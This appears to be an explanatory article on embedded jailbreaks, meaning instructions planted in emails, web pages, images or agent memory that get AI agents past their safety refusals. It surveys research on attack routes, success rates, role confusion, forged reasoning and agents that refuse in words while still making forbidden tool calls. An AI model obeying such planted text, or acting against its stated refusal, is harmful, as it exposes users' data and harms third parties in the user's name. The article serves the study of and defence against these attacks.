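# Embedded jailbreaks: instructions in ordinary content that bypass an AI agent's safety training

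## What an embedded jailbreak is

An embedded jailbreak is text or an image, placed in ordinary material such as a web page, email or document, that leads an AI agent reading it to do or say something its safety training should make it refuse. It combines the aim of a jailbreak with the delivery method of an indirect prompt injection, two older attacks on language models. In a jailbreak, a user words a message so that the model drops a refusal. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions where someone else's agent will come across them.

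The first widely used chatbots read little besides what their users typed. Agents also read emails, web pages and code that strangers wrote, and they can send mail, spend money and run programs. Researchers have tested in several ways whether a model that refuses a harmful request from its user also refuses it when it arrives in an email, but these tests do not all measure the same thing.

### One running text

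An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. The model only produces text, and an ordinary program around it does the rest. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that program for Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The program combines the standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer for the user or a request to call a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. The program runs the requested tool, adds the output (the tool result) to the end of the prompt, and sends the prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns an answer, which can take hundreds of rounds. Each new prompt begins with the entire old one, unless the text grows too long and the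 program replaces it with a summary.

When an agent opens a stranger's email, the email's contents end up in the same text as the user's request. Labels mark which is which. In Codex, for example, each message in the prompt has a role, such as system, developer or user, that indicates how much weight it should get. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that the model receives one continuous sequence, in which only markers separate the operator's instructions from a tool result, and that the same machinery processes both. A model can learn in training to give less weight to instructions in a tool result, but nothing in its architecture forces it to.

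The risk comes from untrusted content, meaning anything an agent reads that neither its user nor its operator (whoever set the agent up) wrote.

### Who attacks and who gets hurt

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In the simplest case, a direct request, the user asks for something harmful in plain words without trying to get around a refusal. In a direct jailbreak, the user phrases the message so that the model complies with a request it would otherwise refuse. In both cases, the user is the wrongdoer and the harm usually falls on other people. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) treats jailbreaks as attacks by a system's primary user, who wants to misuse it.

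In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who never talks to the model and only needs to be able to write somewhere the agent will read. The user has done nothing wrong and, as NIST notes, is often the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares the attack to phishing. In its example, a user asks an agent to answer the overnight email, and one message misleads the agent into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker.

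*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept in February 2023. Earlier work on hostile prompts had assumed that the user wrote them. Greshake and colleagues built mock applications on OpenAI's models, with a search tool, a mailbox and a memory that returned prepared content. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions planted in test pages got Bing Chat to coax a user into giving their name, push a phishing link and misreport search results. In the mock email client, the planted text made the model email copies of that text to other people. Code completion was more resistant. Planted comments could steer GitHub Copilot, but they lost much of their effect inside larger programs.

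A footnote in the same paper describes an early embedded jailbreak on a live product, Bing Chat. At that time, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, but the model followed one that it read on a page. A filter deleted plainly forbidden output mid-sentence, yet the model stayed in character in its later answers. This evidence is only suggestive, because Greshake and colleagues give no counts and the comparison doesn't separate Microsoft's check on typed messages from the model's own resistance to jailbreaks. The check evidently did not cover retrieved pages, but because it ended the session, the footnote doesn't show whether the model would have resisted the same jailbreak from a user.

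Writers have confused the two attacks ever since. Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. In his definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection exploits an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, while jailbreaking tries to defeat the model's safety filters. A single attack can meet both definitions, because prompt injection is defined by the route an attack takes and jailbreaking by its target. Hofer and colleagues also call the two "often conflated" and distinguish them by what the attacker wants.

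Embedded jailbreaks do not fit neatly into NIST's taxonomy. It lists misuse as an aim of direct attacks but not of indirect injection, whose aims are disrupting a service, corrupting its output and exposing private data. It does list jailbreaking as a technique for indirect injection, used to replace the operator's instructions with the attacker's.

*AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues posted on SSRN in March 2026, lists "embedded jailbreak sequences" as a separate kind of attack. The paper sorts hostile web content into six classes by what it targets: an agent's perception, reasoning, memory or actions, the interplay of many agents, or the human supervisor. Embedded jailbreak sequences belong to the class that targets actions. Franklin and colleagues define them as jailbreaks in external resources, such as websites, that the agent takes in during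 normal operation. Once in the prompt, the text overrides the model's safety training and induces a "compliant, unconstrained state". They add that a jailbreak is often the first step in a chain of attacks that leads to data theft or fraud. They use the term only for ordinary, visible elements of a page and classify hidden text separately. This makes evidence harder to compare, because a model can read both hidden and visible text, and the wider sense of "embedded jailbreak" covers both.

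### Three outcomes that studies merge

Studies of planted instructions tend to report "successful attacks", and at least three different things can lie behind the phrase.

The mildest kind, as far as safety training goes, is *diversion*, in which the agent drops or alters its user's task and does something else that it would have done without objection if the user had asked. In one of Greshake and colleagues' tests, for example, the planted text made a model talk like a pirate. Emailing the user's bank statements to a stranger is also a diversion. It can seriously harm the user, but people have good reasons to email their own bank statements, and a model should not refuse a user who asks. The model fails here by not distinguishing its user's instructions from someone else's.

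A *refused act* is something the agent would decline if its own user asked for it directly, such as writing a threat or helping with a fraud. *Weakened refusals* are more general. After reading the planted text, the model complies with later harmful requests, whoever makes them. Bing Chat's lingering persona suggests this can happen, and Franklin and colleagues describe this state. Both effects bypass safety training. An attack that achieves only diversion doesn't, so it is an indirect prompt injection but not an embedded jailbreak.

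To tell a refused act from a diversion, researchers need a control in which the same model refuses the same act when asked directly. Many studies have no such control, and some instead select tasks that the model will perform on request. AgentDojo, a widely used test environment in which agents handle mock email, banking, travel and team chat, runs the attacker's tasks as ordinary user requests to check that an agent can do them. An agent that passes this check does the tasks when asked directly, so its later failures under attack are diversions. The distinction also depends on the model, since one model may refuse an act that another performs routinely.

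Much of the evidence that Franklin and colleagues cite for embedded jailbreaks has this problem. They report success rates of up to 93% for fake notifications on a simulated Android phone, and describe pop-ups that draw agents away from their users' goals. In both cases, the agents fail to stay on task. Their clearest example of a model's refusals failing is a single crafted image that makes the model comply with a wide range of harmful instructions, but in that experiment the image came with the prompt rather than from content an agent found while working.

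The phrase "safety training" is also ambiguous. It can mean training a model to refuse harmful requests, but OpenAI also uses it for training a model to recognise and ignore injections. A model could be good at one and poor at the other, and developers test the two separately. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, for example, lists malicious use of agents and robustness to prompt injection as different evaluations. An embedded jailbreak has to get past both defences, or get past one in a way that makes the other fail.

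### An inbox, stage by stage

Suppose an attacker emails an office worker one evening, and the next morning the worker asks an agent to sort the email and draft replies. Most of the attacker's message looks like routine correspondence, but one passage is addressed to whatever software will process the mailbox. That passage may be in plain view or in a form that a human reader would not notice. The message has had no effect yet, and the attacker has no access to the account, the agent or the model.

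The agent calls its mailbox tool, which returns thirty messages, and the program appends them all to the prompt. The prompt now contains the operator's instructions, the worker's request, twenty-nine ordinary emails, and one email with instructions from a stranger.

Then the model writes its next step. If all goes well, it treats the passage as part of an email to sort, perhaps flags it as suspicious, and carries on. Otherwise the result depends on what the attacker wanted and what the model gives way to:

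- If the passage calls for an act that is innocent in itself, the agent may be diverted. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) shows a case from the company's own testing. The user wanted an out-of-office reply, the agent met a planted email on the way, and it sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. An automated attacker, which OpenAI had trained for the purpose with privileged access to the agent's reasoning, found this attack.
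- If the passage calls for an email that harasses a colleague, and the agent writes and sends it although it would have declined the same request from the worker, that is a refused act.
- If the passage calls for no act at all and only changes how the model treats harmful requests, the sorting may finish normally. The weakened refusals come to light when someone later asks for something the model ought to refuse.

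An agent's prompt grows with each step, and this matters most when a planted passage weakens the model's refusals. The passage stays in the prompt, so the model reads it again at every later step. Greshake and colleagues found that the effect of the planted text lasted for the whole session in most of their cases. When they gave a mock application a long-term memory, the model saved part of the attack there and was compromised again in a new session after reading that memory.

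The agent acts from the worker's account, so the colleague who receives the harassing email sees the worker's name on it. Some products ask the user to confirm before an agent sends mail, which gives them a last chance to notice the problem.

### What an attack success rate counts

The usual measure in this field is the attack success rate, which researchers calculate either per attempt or per test case. The per-attempt rate is the share of all tries in which the attacker reaches the goal. The per-test-case rate is the share of scenarios in which the attacker does so, where a scenario is one combination of a user's task, a setting and an attacker's goal. If a scenario allows several tries, one success is normally enough for it to count. The two rates can differ widely. Suppose researchers run ten scenarios with twenty tries each, and exactly one try works in each of four scenarios and none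 work in the other six. The rate is 4 in 200, or 2%, per attempt, and 4 in 10, or 40%, per test case.

A simple formula connects a single try with many. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5. If each attempt has that chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 7% in fifteen attempts and about 39% in a hundred. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites a rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts for the newer Claude Opus 5, from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. This is comparable to the 7% figure rather than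 the 0.5% one, so Opus 5 may be more resistant, but the two tests used different attacks and can't establish which model is.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can mislead badly. Attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat's report on the safety document that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% on the eighth attempt and been almost 100% long before the 200th. The likely reason for the gap is that some scenarios are vulnerable to almost any attack while others resist everything the attacker has, and more attempts at the resistant ones add little. If 5% of scenarios always fell and the rest never did, the rate would be 5% after one attempt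 and still 5% after a thousand. Repeating much the same text also adds little, because a model that ignored it once will probably ignore it again.

Other kinds of dependence between attempts have the opposite effect. In an adaptive attack, the attacker develops the text against the particular model or defence under test and learns from each failure, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. Defenders also respond to attacks by blocking accounts, updating their monitors and retraining the model. A success rate measured before these changes applies only to the old system.

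The definitions of these rates also need checking. Hofer and colleagues report a success rate of about 5% against GPT-5, and 30% when the attacker gets four independent attempts. Four attempts at 5% each cannot produce more than 20%, whether or not they are independent, so the two figures probably measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, are based on comparing success rates that are not comparable. A single model's rate also varies by setting. The same Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

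## How embedded instructions pass as content and why refusals can fail

A planted passage counts as a successful attack only if four things happen. Someone places it where an agent will find it, the agent reads it, the model treats it as an instruction rather than as material to work on, and the model complies instead of refusing. Training to refuse harmful requests mainly affects the fourth step, but much of the evidence people cite for embedded jailbreaks concerns the third.

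### Where attackers put the text

Instructions can be placed in text that people do not see. A web page contains code and descriptions that a browser never displays, and an agent may read all of it. Documents can also contain hidden text. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keuper in which scientific manuscripts carried instructions invisible to human readers, and AI reviewers became significantly more likely to recommend acceptance. A website can also show agents a different page from the one people see, if its server can tell an agent from a person.

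Other attacks use visible text that looks routine, such as a notification, a pop-up or a paragraph in an email. Franklin and colleagues use the term "embedded jailbreaks" only for this class, although some of the benchmarks they cite for it used hidden page elements. On phones, visible text is almost the only option. *MobileProbe* (2026) reports that Android isolates apps from one another so well that outsiders can rarely plant hidden page code, and that the demonstrated attacks arrive through ordinary third-party content.

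Images and sound recordings can carry instructions too. Franklin and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Bagdasaryan and colleagues made barely noticeable changes to media files. When a user asked an innocent question about such a file, the model followed the attacker's instruction. In a 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues crafted a single image that contains no particular instruction but makes a model less likely to refuse requests in general. This is much closer to the purpose of an embedded jailbreak, though Qi and colleagues supplied the image along with the prompt.

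The last class is text that the agent retrieves later. Many agents search a document collection for passages that match a question, and some keep notes from earlier sessions. Franklin and colleagues cite work in which a handful of crafted documents in a large collection steered the answers to chosen questions. They also cite an attack on agents' memories that succeeded more than 80% of the time and left other behaviour largely unchanged. In another experiment, an attacker without direct access to the memory got malicious records into it through a series of interactions with the agent. Much of this research aims to make an agent believe something false, and an agent with false beliefs can do damage even if it still refuses everything it was trained to refuse.

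### What the agent takes in

Hidden text can affect an agent only if the surrounding program passes it to the model. Some programs pass a page's full source, while others pass only the displayed text, a screenshot or a structured list of buttons and labels. The same planted passage can therefore reach one agent and not another, even if both run on the same model.

Franklin and colleagues report that hidden instructions altered a model's summary in 15–29% of cases in a set of 280 web pages. The figures come from *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (Verma and Yadav, 2025). Verma and Yadav built 282 pages and left half of them clean, so the percentages apply to about 140 pages, with 41 successes for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 22 for Google's Gemma 9B. They used eight ways of hiding the text, one per page, and all the successes came from four of them. They also gave the models each page's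 full source along with the displayed text, so the result does not carry over to agents that see only what a browser shows.

These models only wrote summaries and had no tools. In the one example Verma and Yadav print, the hidden text is a request for a playful writing style, which the model would have adopted for any user who asked. So the experiment gives a rough idea of how often two models follow hidden text, but no evidence about refusals.

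The 93% success rate for fake phone notifications is the highest of fifteen results for the strongest attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which tested five models in three agent designs on 61 tasks. The median was 36%, and GPT-4o, the best-known model tested, peaked at 72%. The attack used a notification claiming that the task was already finished, which appeared while the model was still working out its next step. That step took between 3 and 12 seconds on average, so the agent then acted on a screen that had changed. This timing would cause errors even in an agent that ignored the notification's text.

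GLM-4V-Plus, the model behind the 93% figure, completed only 13% of its tasks in that agent design without any attack, and 11% under attack. A few weak agents did better under attack because the message got them out of loops of repeating finished steps. These attacks are diversions, because a user may tell an agent that a task is finished and the agent should believe it.

Input format also mattered in Chen and colleagues' tests, though which format was safer depended on the model. With the misleading message alone, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 59% of tasks when it worked from screenshots and in 29% when it worked from a text description of the screen. For Qwen-VL-Max, the rates were 26% with screenshots and 34% with text. *GhostEI-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for phone agents, cautions that such studies often test a single kind of injection in isolation, whereas real screens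 are full of pop-ups and advertisements.

An embedded attack also depends on the agent opening the page, which is more likely when the user's task is innocent. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) a web address and either a harmful request or a request to summarise the page. The models fetched the page for 95–100% of the summary requests. For harmful requests, the rate ranged from 8% to 90%, depending on the model. Three commercial models fetched it for 93–99% of summary requests and 21–44% of harmful ones. Some models therefore often stop at a harmful request before reading anything, but this safeguard doesn't help when the user only wants a summary, because the model encounters the harmful text only after fetching the page.

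### How content becomes an instruction

An agent can't protect itself by ignoring everything it reads. According to *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), screen content is necessary context for the task and may also contain an attacker's instructions. The model has to separate the two, and the most common explanation for its failures is that it receives everything as one continuous text with labels.

If this explanation is right, labels will never give a firm guarantee, and some attacks will succeed against any model that reads untrusted content. Both predictions fit what researchers see. But the explanation doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed, or why one wording works and another fails on the same model. It also can't account for differences between current agents built on language models, because all of them read instructions and content as a single text stream. Developers have had some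 success training models to give less weight to instructions in tool results, which would be impossible if the single stream alone determined whether attacks succeed.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model works out who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, and much less from its label. To test this, they needed to measure who the model internally takes the speaker to be. They took ordinary web text with no instructions in it and wrapped identical passages in the labels for five roles: system, user, the model's own reasoning, the model's answer, and tool result. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal state which label a passage had. Because the passages were the same under every label, the probe could learn only how the labels themselves affect that state.

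Ye and colleagues then ran the probe on real conversations. In a short exchange about gardening, it assigned the model's reasoning to the reasoning role with 85% probability when the labels were correct. The probability was 83% with all labels removed and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as the user's. The style of the text alone produced nearly the same internal state as the label did. A test more relevant to agents used 200 conversations and four open-weight models. When text written by real users was relabelled as a tool result, the probe still identified it as user text with 76–88% probability, and never as a tool result with more than 20%.

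Labels also fail for the operator's standing instructions. As these instructions get longer, their later parts register less as system text, and inserting extra system labels does not help. Ye and colleagues think this is why models tend to lose track of standing instructions when they are long. The finding also suggests that style is one of several cues, since here the position of the text determines how strongly it registers as system text.

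To connect the probe to actual attacks, Ye and colleagues planted the same command in web pages, using 212 different framings, and asked an agent to summarise the pages. The command was to upload a private file. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group where the command scored lowest as user text on the probe to 70% in the group where it scored highest. The probe reading predicts the outcome, since it is taken before the model writes anything. It is harder to establish whether it causes the outcome, because a framing that makes text sound like the user's may also make it more persuasive in other ways.

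A second set of experiments, in which Ye and colleagues made text resemble the model's own reasoning, gives better evidence of cause. Models generally act on their own conclusions without checking them again, so text that passes for reasoning should get past a refusal. On a standard set of 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models complied with 0–4% of plain requests and conventional jailbreaks, and with about 60% of requests that came with forged reasoning. The GPT-5 models complied with forged reasoning less often than the older ones, at 17–52%. Absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones, at 60% against 63%. When Ye and colleagues kept the argument but removed the stylistic resemblance, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. If the arguments themselves had caused the models to comply, the rewording should have made little difference.

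None of these experiments quite tests an embedded jailbreak. The harmful requests tested refusals, but the user typed them, so they were direct jailbreaks. In the agent tests, the text came from a web page, and forged reasoning raised the success rate to 56–70%, from 2% or less for most of the models. But the goal was again to upload a private file, which many agents would do if their own user asked. Ye and colleagues also ran their probes on only four models of moderate size, and the probes assume that a role corresponds to a single direction in the model's internal state.

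*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compares an adapted version of this probe with four other internal signals on two newer open-weight models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. Each model read 2,000 planted attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs. Gupta and Tembey computed the chance that each signal would rank a random attack above a random harmless input, separately for attacks that worked and attacks that failed. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect ranking would give 100%.

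The role probe detected successful attacks better than failed ones, at 82% against 63% on Qwen and 80% against 76% on Gemma. This agrees with Ye and colleagues, although the gap on Gemma is small and the adapted probe measured resemblance to system text instead of user text. A signal based on the model's attention, which is how strongly each part of the text feeds into what the model computes next, did better. It rises when attention shifts away from the user's instruction, and it reached 95% on Qwen and 89% on Gemma for successful attacks, against 69% and 64% for failed ones. Role confusion is therefore probably part of the mechanism, but attention is a better guide to whether an attack has worked. That may be because a model can hardly follow an instruction without attending to it.

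A third signal in the comparison is a probe that developers train to detect whether an injection is present. On both models, it did better on attacks that failed than on those that succeeded, scoring 90% against 64% on Qwen. This may be because models resist best when a passage looks like attacks from their training. Ye and colleagues similarly argue that current models mostly recognise known attack patterns and cannot reliably tell where a piece of text came from. If they are right, unfamiliar attacks should get through far more often than familiar ones.

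A model may notice an attack and still go along with it. Gupta and Tembey cite a 2026 study of a small model, Qwen3-8B, in which Dong and colleagues examined 634 steps where an injection was present and an internal probe had registered it. In 47% of those steps, the model explicitly described the risk and then did nothing to defend itself. At least in small models, then, some attacks succeed because the model doesn't act on a risk it has noticed, which counts against the view that prompt injection is entirely a failure of perception.

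### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model that accepts a planted passage as an instruction may still refuse to follow it if it is harmful. The oldest explanation of why it might not refuse comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which argued that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the training that gives a model its abilities. A model can therefore understand a harmful request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. The paper was about chatbots, but the idea extends easily to agents. It predicts that refusals will weaken as the setting becomes less like chat, and that safety training in one setting will help only partly in another.

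Early results on agents support the first prediction. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that GPT-4o complied with 12% of a set of harmful requests in chat and 74% of them as a browser agent, with no jailbreak. In another study, a web agent did not refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although the same model refused all of them when used on its own. These models are now old, and the drop in refusals could come from the agent's standing instructions, the presence of tools, or the way researchers reworded the requests.

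*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) separated some of these causes by giving eight open-weight models the same harmful requests while changing the setting one step at a time. Telling the models in the system prompt that they were agents made little difference. They refused less often when they were shown the relevant tools but still told to reply in prose, and less often again when told to use the tools. Between plain chat and full tool use, refusal rates dropped in all eight models, from 94% to 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 94% to 78% in Gemma-4-12B. Because the models refused at similar rates in chat but at very different rates with tools, a good record in chat is a poor guide to how an agent will behave.

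Rodríguez and colleagues then examined whether models with tools fail to detect that a request is harmful, or detect the harm but don't refuse. They found mostly the latter. From the models' internal states, they could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost as well as in chat. But in chat, the models refused even when the internal signal of harm was fairly weak, while with tools they refused only when it was strong. The difference was largest for requests with the weakest signal of harm.

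Refusals were also easier to overturn when the models had tools than in chat. With tools, an automated search for small changes to the prompt overturned 83–100% of refusals within 40 steps in five of seven models. In chat, the same search overturned no more than 25%, except in one model whose refusals were easy to overturn in both settings. The other two models, both Gemma 4, lost 20–25% of their refusals with tools and none in chat. All of these tests ran with extended reasoning switched off where possible, so the results may not hold for agents that reason before acting.

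Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different measure in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave each harmful request to five open-weight models in chat and again with tools. Between 10% and 52% of the requests that a model refused in chat, depending on the model, led to a forbidden tool call when tools were available. The low end of that range makes Command R 7B look safer than it is, because the model made a tool call on only 11% of harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe.

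Earlier research had found a direction in a model's internal state associated with refusing. Gupta and colleagues found that this signal was weaker when tools were present in four of the five models, and that a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call in all five. Restoring the signal to its level in chat reversed only 13–34% of the unsafe calls in four of the models, so the weaker signal doesn't fully explain them. In the fifth, Gemma 3, it reversed 90%, almost entirely because the model stopped calling tools. The signal seems to affect whether the model acts more than whether it acts safely. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that their prompts with tools were worded differently from their chat prompts, so they can't attribute the whole gap to the tools.

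A model can refuse a request in words and still make the forbidden tool call. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found cases of this in every one. Even when standing instructions stressed safety, it happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs with a forbidden request, or about 5%. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the model's words only after its last tool call, so some of these cases may be late refusals, in which the model fetched confidential records, saw what they were and then declined to discuss them. That is better for the person whose records they are than full disclosure, but the agent has still carried out the forbidden step. In Nawal and colleagues' tests on smaller models, a written refusal accompanied a third of the calls that the models made on harmful requests.

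The size of this gap can change, however. Gupta and colleagues found that safety reminders reduced unsafe tool calls in all five models they tested. In Gemma 3, the share of requests refused in chat that still led to unsafe calls fell from 25% to 3%. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests of six models, the wording of the standing instructions changed the share of safe runs by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. Nawal and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests using only plain-text examples, which also reduced harmful tool calls but did not eliminate them. Wei and colleagues' second prediction therefore also holds up, since safety training carries over from chat to tools, but only partly.

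In all of these experiments, the harmful request came from the user. Gupta and colleagues state that their set-up could not produce an instruction hidden in a document, and they leave that case to future work. The results show that agents refuse less than chatbots, but not that an agent refuses less when the same request arrives in an email than when its user types it.

### Acting on the user's authority

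Computer security has an older name for part of the problem, the "confused deputy", which means a program that another party tricks into misusing its special permissions. Franklin and colleagues trace the term to a 1988 paper by Hardy and apply it to agents that leak private data. The agent can read the user's files and send messages, and the attacker can do neither.

On this account, attacks should work best for acts that the user is entitled to order, and the damage should grow with the agent's permissions. The second prediction is almost true by definition. For the first, Franklin and colleagues cite attacks that presented sending out local files and passwords as a helpful step in the user's task. Across five web agents, these attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. In a simulated bank, simpler messages succeeded about 20% of the time. Neither result was compared with a case in which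 the user lacked the authority to order the same act, so they illustrate the account but don't really test it. Studies of model internals would also have little to look for, because the weakness lies in the permissions that people give the agent.

The confused deputy explains diversions well, because an attacker who wants the user's bank statements can borrow the user's right to them. It is a poor explanation of refused acts such as writing a threat, which no user has the right to have an agent do, so the attacker has no authority to borrow. Some acts fall in between, such as opening a patient's records, which is proper for one user and a violation for another. In these cases, a planted passage that seems to come from an authorised person could make an agent comply when it would otherwise refuse.

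On this account, training a model to refuse certain kinds of action is also an awkward remedy. Ye and colleagues point out that a model that treats every upload as suspect will obstruct users who want to upload something. This is much less of a problem for threats and fraud, because few legitimate users ask for them.

### Two probabilities

The third and fourth stages combine in a simple formula. Once an agent has read a planted passage, the chance that the attack succeeds is

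P(success) = P(treated as an instruction) × P(not refused, given that it was treated as an instruction).

For a direct request the first factor is practically 1, because the model takes what its user types as an instruction. An embedded request starts with a handicap, and it has to make up for that in the second factor. The numbers in this table are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Request | Treated as an instruction | Not refused, given that | Success |
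|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, refused 95% of the time | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Embedded, refusals still at 95% | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Embedded, refusals down to about 83% | 30% | 16.7% | 5% |
| Embedded, refusals down to 10% | 30% | 90% | 27% |

Embedding leaves the attacker worse off by a factor of more than three if refusals stay at 95%, and more than five times better off if they fall to 10%. The attacker breaks even when refusals are at about 83%. In general, let *p* be the chance that the model treats the planted passage as an instruction, *e* the chance that it complies once it has done so, and *d* the chance that it complies with the direct request. Embedding helps the attacker only if *p* × *e* > *d*, or equivalently *e* > *d*/*p*.

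Since *e* cannot be greater than 1, embedding cannot help when *d* is at least as large as *p*. If a model complies with 40% of direct requests but follows only 30% of planted passages, an attacker has no reason to embed a request. Likewise, if a jailbreak succeeds 40% of the time when a user types it, an embedded version with *p* = 30% cannot match it, even if it suppresses every refusal. Embedding helps most against models that refuse nearly all direct requests but still follow a fair share of planted passages. An attacker with no access to the agent may embed the request anyway, because they have no direct route.

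The explanations above affect different factors. The shared text stream and the confusion about roles raise *p*. But if the model can't tell a planted passage from the user's own words, it should refuse the embedded request exactly as often as it would refuse the same request from the user. Then *e* equals *d*, and the embedded request does no better than the direct one even if *p* is 1. Impersonating the user is therefore enough to divert an agent, but not to make it do something it would refuse to do for its user.

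Giving a model tools raises the success rate of planted instructions (*e*), but it also raises the success rate of direct requests (*d*) if the direct attacker is using the same agent. In tests by Rodríguez and colleagues that used no planted text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of harmful requests in chat and 10% with tools. Someone who compared chat requests with instructions planted in an agent's mailbox would wrongly attribute most of that difference to the planting. A fair comparison sends both requests to the same agent with the same tools.

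Embedding a harmful request works better than having the user type it only if one of two things happens. The model may apply a weaker check to harmful requests in tool results than to the same requests from its user, perhaps because its developers mostly trained it to refuse users. Or the planted text may pass for something the model gives more weight than user messages, such as its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues' forged reasoning shows that the second can happen. But forged reasoning also works when a user types it, so it gives embedding an advantage only if models more easily mistake it for their own reasoning in a tool result.

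Filling in the formula with *p* from the published experiments on diversions and *e* from those on tool use would give a product that means little, because the two sets of experiments used different models and tasks. The factors also depend on each other. A passage that asks for something harmful is more conspicuous than one that asks for a change of style, so a model is probably quicker to recognise it as an attack. Success rates for diversions would then overstate *p* for harmful requests. And if an agent carries on with its task, an observer often can't tell whether it treated the passage as content or as an instruction that it silently refused.

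The formula also leaves out passages that give no order and only weaken later refusals. Nawal and colleagues faced a similar problem with harmful requests from users, and their solution was to add a second term. They split the total chance of harm into the part that follows a tool call and the part that occurs without one:

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm, given a call) + P(no call) × P(harm, given no call).

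A model can give more harmful responses from its own knowledge than through the tool. Mistral-7B called the tool on only 8% of harmful requests, which makes it look like the safest of the seven models, but it often answered harmfully without the tool, and its total rate of harmful responses was 67%. Similarly, planted text could do harm even if the model never follows it as an instruction, by making the model more likely to comply with a later harmful request. Nawal and colleagues note that a retrieved page can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody designed it to.

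## Experiments that change only how the request arrives

The simplest way to measure the effect of embedding is to give one agent the same harmful request by two routes, with the user typing it in half of the runs and an email or web page containing it in the other half. Few published experiments change only the route. Many compare a chatbot with an agent but have the user make the request in both cases, so they measure the effect of the agent setting rather than of embedding. Others compare the two routes but also change the wording, the task or the rest of the system. When interpreting any of these results, it helps to know whether the direct request was plain or a jailbreak, and whether the agent would have refused the act in the first place.

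### The user asks a chatbot, then an agent

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, tested eight leading models of 2024 as chatbots and as agents operating a web browser. Their test set, BrowserART, has 100 harmful tasks, such as posting defamation or trying to get into someone else's account, each with a chat version. For most tasks, the agents worked on imitation websites. In the basic test, the user asked directly for the harmful act in both settings. The rise from 12% in chat to 74% in the browser that *A Survey on Agentic Security* quotes for GPT-4o comes from this test.

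That rise was not typical. GPT-4-turbo also did badly as an agent, complying with 67% of the browser tasks, but the other six models complied with 10% to 25%. Kumar and colleagues report that refusals weakened least in Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1.

The survey also reports rates of 100% for GPT-4o and 41% for Claude 3 Opus under combined attacks. In these tests, the user tried four direct jailbreaks on the tasks that the agent had refused, and a task counted if the plain request or any of the jailbreaks worked. Each model therefore had up to five chances to fail on each task. One jailbreak, in which people reworded each request by hand, accounted for nearly all of the combined rates, reaching 98% for GPT-4o and 40% for Opus without the other three.

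Kumar and colleagues tested two possible causes of the gap between chat and browser. An agent's prompt is long, so they put about 25,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) of code from a Wikipedia page in front of the chat requests. Only Gemini 1.5 complied noticeably more often. They also gave the chatbots dummy tools, which barely changed how often the models refused. The researchers' best guess is that refusal training had included too few agent-like situations, in which a long context and tools occur together.

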